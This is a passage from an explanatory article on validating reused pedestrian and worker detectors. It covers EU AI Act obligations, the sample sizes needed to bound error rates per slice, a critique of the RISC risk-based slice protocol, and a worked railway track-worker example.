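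These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was the lack of harmonised standards. The law presumes that a system built to these standards complies. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

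Even then, most of the Act will not apply directly to vehicles. Section B of its first annex lists products that remain under their own safety laws, including cars, trains, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in these products. The EU plans to write equivalent requirements into those laws "in due course".

Where the Act applies in full, as it does to many medical devices, it divides responsibility between the company that reuses a system and the one that made it. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its legal provider. Under the July 2026 text, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly stated that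 its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and other components must agree in writing on what information and help they will give. The amendment also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines.

The duty to sign an agreement does not cover components that their makers publish under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, counts models among these components. A network that only detects people is not a general-purpose model, so the Act only encourages its developers to publish documentation such as model cards (European Commission, *Recital 89*). A team that downloads a free model may therefore have to rely on whatever its publisher chose to document, without the legal right to information that a buyer has.

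The law can also make some slices harder to test, because labels for skin colour may count as sensitive personal data. The amendment lets companies process such data to detect bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and they must delete the data afterwards. On a plain reading, this permission does not cover high-risk AI in Section B products, so a carmaker would need another legal basis for the same test.

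### How many images does a slice need?

Suppose a team wants to show that a detector's error rate on a slice is below 1%. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of getting $n$ independent images right without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, a detector with an error rate of exactly 1% must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$0.99^n\le0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx298.1$$

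The team therefore needs 299 images without a failure. With one failure it needs 473, and with two it needs 628. For an error rate below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 images without a failure.

A good detector can easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting all 299 images right. A detector would need an error rate of about 0.035% to pass nine times out of ten. A team should therefore plan for more than 300 images unless it expects the detector to be far better than the target.

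The test requires collecting more images when a slice is rare. If a combination of attributes occurs in 1% of images, a team that collects images at random needs about 30,000 of them to find 300 that show it.

The number of images needed depends more on how rare the rarest slice is than on how many slices there are. Nine two-valued attributes give 162 slices of one or two attributes, but each image belongs to 45 of them (nine single attributes and 36 pairs). If every attribute were evenly split and unrelated to the others, each pair would contain a quarter of the images, so 1,200 images would be enough to give all 162 slices about 300 or more. But two unrelated attributes that each occur in 10% of images occur together in only 1%, so 300 images of that pair would require a total of 30,000.

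With many slices, some will also pass by luck. If all 162 had an error rate of exactly 1%, about eight would pass. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5%, the team would have to require 805 images per slice instead of 299.

All these figures assume independent images, but neighbouring video frames of the same person are far from independent. The formula for effective pool size applies here too. If the detector's results on 30 frames of one person have a correlation of 0.5, the frames count as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent images. The team would need about 4,650 frames, 30 from each of about 155 people, to match 300 independent images.

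### Choosing slices by risk

No team can afford 30,000 images for every rare combination, so it has to set priorities. RISC (risk-informed slice coverage), a protocol published in August 2026, does this by estimating risk. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, starts with a language model that proposes dangerous conditions for a given system and domain. Engineers review the list and turn each condition into a rule that a program can check, such as low average brightness for night scenes. Each slice $i$ then receives a weight:

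$$w_i\propto\frac{\text{Severity}_i\times\text{Exposure}_i\times\text{Overreliance}_i}{\text{Detectability}_i}$$

Severity is the harm a missed hazard could do, and exposure is how plausible the condition is in the domain. Detectability is low if the condition is hard for the model. Overreliance is the risk that good average results will make people trust the model too much. A frame's score is the sum of the weights of its slices, plus an optional term for signs of uncertainty. The team examines the frames with the highest scores. The final report lists the results and every slice with too little data.

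Hüger, who works at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, tried the protocol on pedestrian detection. Hüger prompted GPT-5.5 Thinking for 15 to 25 slices and reduced the list to six. Pedestrians close to vehicles, who might be partly hidden, got the highest weight (0.23), followed by night (0.19), small or distant pedestrians (0.15), glare (0.11), crowds (0.08) and blur (0.05). Hüger left out a slice for pedestrians at crosswalks because no simple signal could identify it reliably. That is a serious gap, since drivers most expect people to step into the road at crosswalks.

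The protocol then selected 200 of 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset. Hüger tested YOLOv8n, a small public detector, on these and on 200 random frames. A frame counted as a critical failure if it belonged to at least one slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it.

| | All 1,000 frames | 200 random frames | 200 frames chosen by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a pedestrian close to a vehicle | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
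| Frames with a small or distant pedestrian | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
| Frames with a crowd | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Night frames | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Frames with glare | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Pedestrians missed | not given | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| Frames with a critical failure | not given | 34.0% | 98.5% |

Most of the rise from 34.0% to 98.5% follows from the definition of a critical failure. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belong to no slice and cannot count as critical failures, so a random sample can be expected to reach about 37% at most. The random sample came close to that limit, so the detector missed someone in roughly nine out of ten of the sampled frames that belonged to a slice. Picking 200 frames at random from those that belonged to a slice would have given around 90%, so the risk weights added little.

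More seriously, three of the six labels depend on the tested detector's own output. A frame gets the label for small pedestrians, crowds or pedestrians near vehicles only if the detector has found at least one person. If it misses everyone, the frame gets none of these labels and often scores zero, so the search tends to miss the most dangerous failures. This also helps explain why the detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians in the supposedly riskier frames. Hüger acknowledges this overlap between labelling and testing. Labelling with a different model would reduce it, although different models often miss the same people.

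The ranking also dropped glare completely. A frame with only glare scores 0.11, and more than enough frames with small pedestrians scored 0.15 or above to fill all 200 places. Hüger had given glare a low weight partly because it was rare in these 1,000 frames. But glare may be more common on the road, and the low weight gives low priority to the condition the team knows least about. Hüger suggests reserving some places for each slice in future, which would help if the pool contained enough examples.

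The reporting rule is useful even without the ranking. The pool has only two night frames, so the trial can't support any claim about night driving, and RISC requires the report to include this limitation next to the overall result.

### What practitioners check

Many practitioners test much less systematically. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) gave 18 practitioners a typical case of reuse. An intern had fine-tuned a ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet, to help blind people recognise which room they are in. The participants saw the model's accuracy, a table of its mistakes and some sample images, and had to decide whether the company could release the model.

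The researchers had hidden several problems in the case. The training pictures were polished photographs from the web, while users would take their own with ordinary cameras. Every living room in the training data had a television, so the model could have learned to rely on the television.

Most participants focused on visible errors. Only two mentioned that changes in the images, such as poorer light, might harm the model's performance, and six were concerned about errors the model makes with high confidence. Of the participants with moderate or long experience in computer vision, 75% discussed searching for hidden failures only when the interviewer raised it. Several were not worried about differences between training and use because they would try to get a "representative" dataset anyway. None had a precise way to judge how severe a failure was.

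The interviews lasted one hour and concerned an invented case, and the participants worked in fields including banking, X-ray diagnosis and airport security. Engineers who follow vehicle safety standards may well be more thorough. But the study suggests that experience alone does not lead people to look for systematic failures, so a team needs a written procedure.

### A worked example: spotting track workers

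Suppose a railway wants cameras on its maintenance trains to warn drivers of workers on the track, and plans to adapt a public detector trained on everyday photographs. The trains run at up to 40 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in fog. If the driver takes two seconds to react and the train then brakes at 0.7 m/s², it needs about 110 metres to stop from top speed.

At 110 metres, a camera with a 50-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide shows a standing worker about 33 pixels tall and a crouching one less than 20. If the detector first shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide, the standing worker is only 11 pixels tall. Published audits provide little evidence about figures this small because the researchers left out the smallest pedestrians.

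**What to ask the supplier.** The railway should ask:

- which images and labels the developers used, and whether they included people in work clothing
- which earlier checkpoint, if any, they started from
- what image size and colour order the model expects
- which slices they tested, with how many images, and which failures they know of
- how they will announce corrections and new versions

The publisher of a free checkpoint may not answer these questions. The railway should then record each missing answer as a gap that its own tests have to fill. It should also ask which earlier checkpoint any backup detector was built from, because a backup built from the same one as the main detector would probably miss many of the same workers.

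Before fine-tuning, the team should check that the installed model gives the same results as the original, because a conversion error could look like a systematic failure. It should then test the unchanged model with the team's own cameras. Crouching workers at night are rare in ordinary footage, so volunteers can act out the scene on a closed track, with 300 staged approaches replacing 30,000 random images.

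Each approach should count as one test, which the detector passes if it finds the worker before the train comes within 110 metres. This avoids treating hundreds of similar frames as separate evidence. The team should use many different volunteers, since approaches with the same person in the same clothes also resemble each other.

The staged slices should include reflective clothing at night, given ADAC's results, as well as crouching workers, workers partly hidden by machinery and workers without a vest. An open-ended search of ordinary footage may reveal problems that nobody listed. The railway can use these first results to choose between checkpoints and, later, to identify which failures the fine-tuned model inherited. The fine-tuning images should include many examples from the weak slices, because fine-tuning can leave a failure in place if none of the new images trigger it.

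**What to test afterwards.** The second round needs new volunteers and new sites. It should repeat every slice, including those the model passed before, since a repair for one slice can cause errors on others. Suppose it gives these results:

| Slice | Approaches | Missed | Highest error rate consistent with the data (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, reflective clothing, day | 900 | 3 | 0.86% |
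| Crouching, reflective clothing, night | 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| Partly hidden by machinery | 300 | 4 | 3.0% |
| No reflective clothing, night | 40 | 0 | 7.2% |

If the target is 1%, only the first two slices meet it. The detector made no errors on workers without reflective clothing at night, but 40 approaches are too few to rule out an error rate of 7%. For workers behind machinery, the observed rate of 1.3% is above the target, so the model needs further repair.

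The railway could also change the operating domain by lowering the speed limit near work sites. At 20 km/h, the train needs only about 33 metres to stop, and a standing worker at that distance is more than 100 pixels tall in the image. The lower limit might therefore improve safety more than another round of training. The team would still have to test the detector at the shorter distance, and slowing the train would not make a worker completely hidden behind a machine visible.

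**What to monitor in use.** A detector cannot record the workers it misses, so the railway needs an independent way to locate them, such as radio tags. Whenever a tag shows someone on the track ahead and the detector gives no warning, the system should save the images for review. If the trains meet 2,000 workers a month and 1% of them belong to a certain slice, observing 300 cases takes 15 months. Monitoring can reveal failures that the tests missed, but it is too slow to replace testing rare slices in advance.

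The railway should repeat the tests when it changes the camera, the image software or the checkpoint. It should also set a date for reviewing the model even if nothing seems wrong, because teams tend to leave a reused model in place. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 provides for new validation and approval before a retrained model goes back into service.
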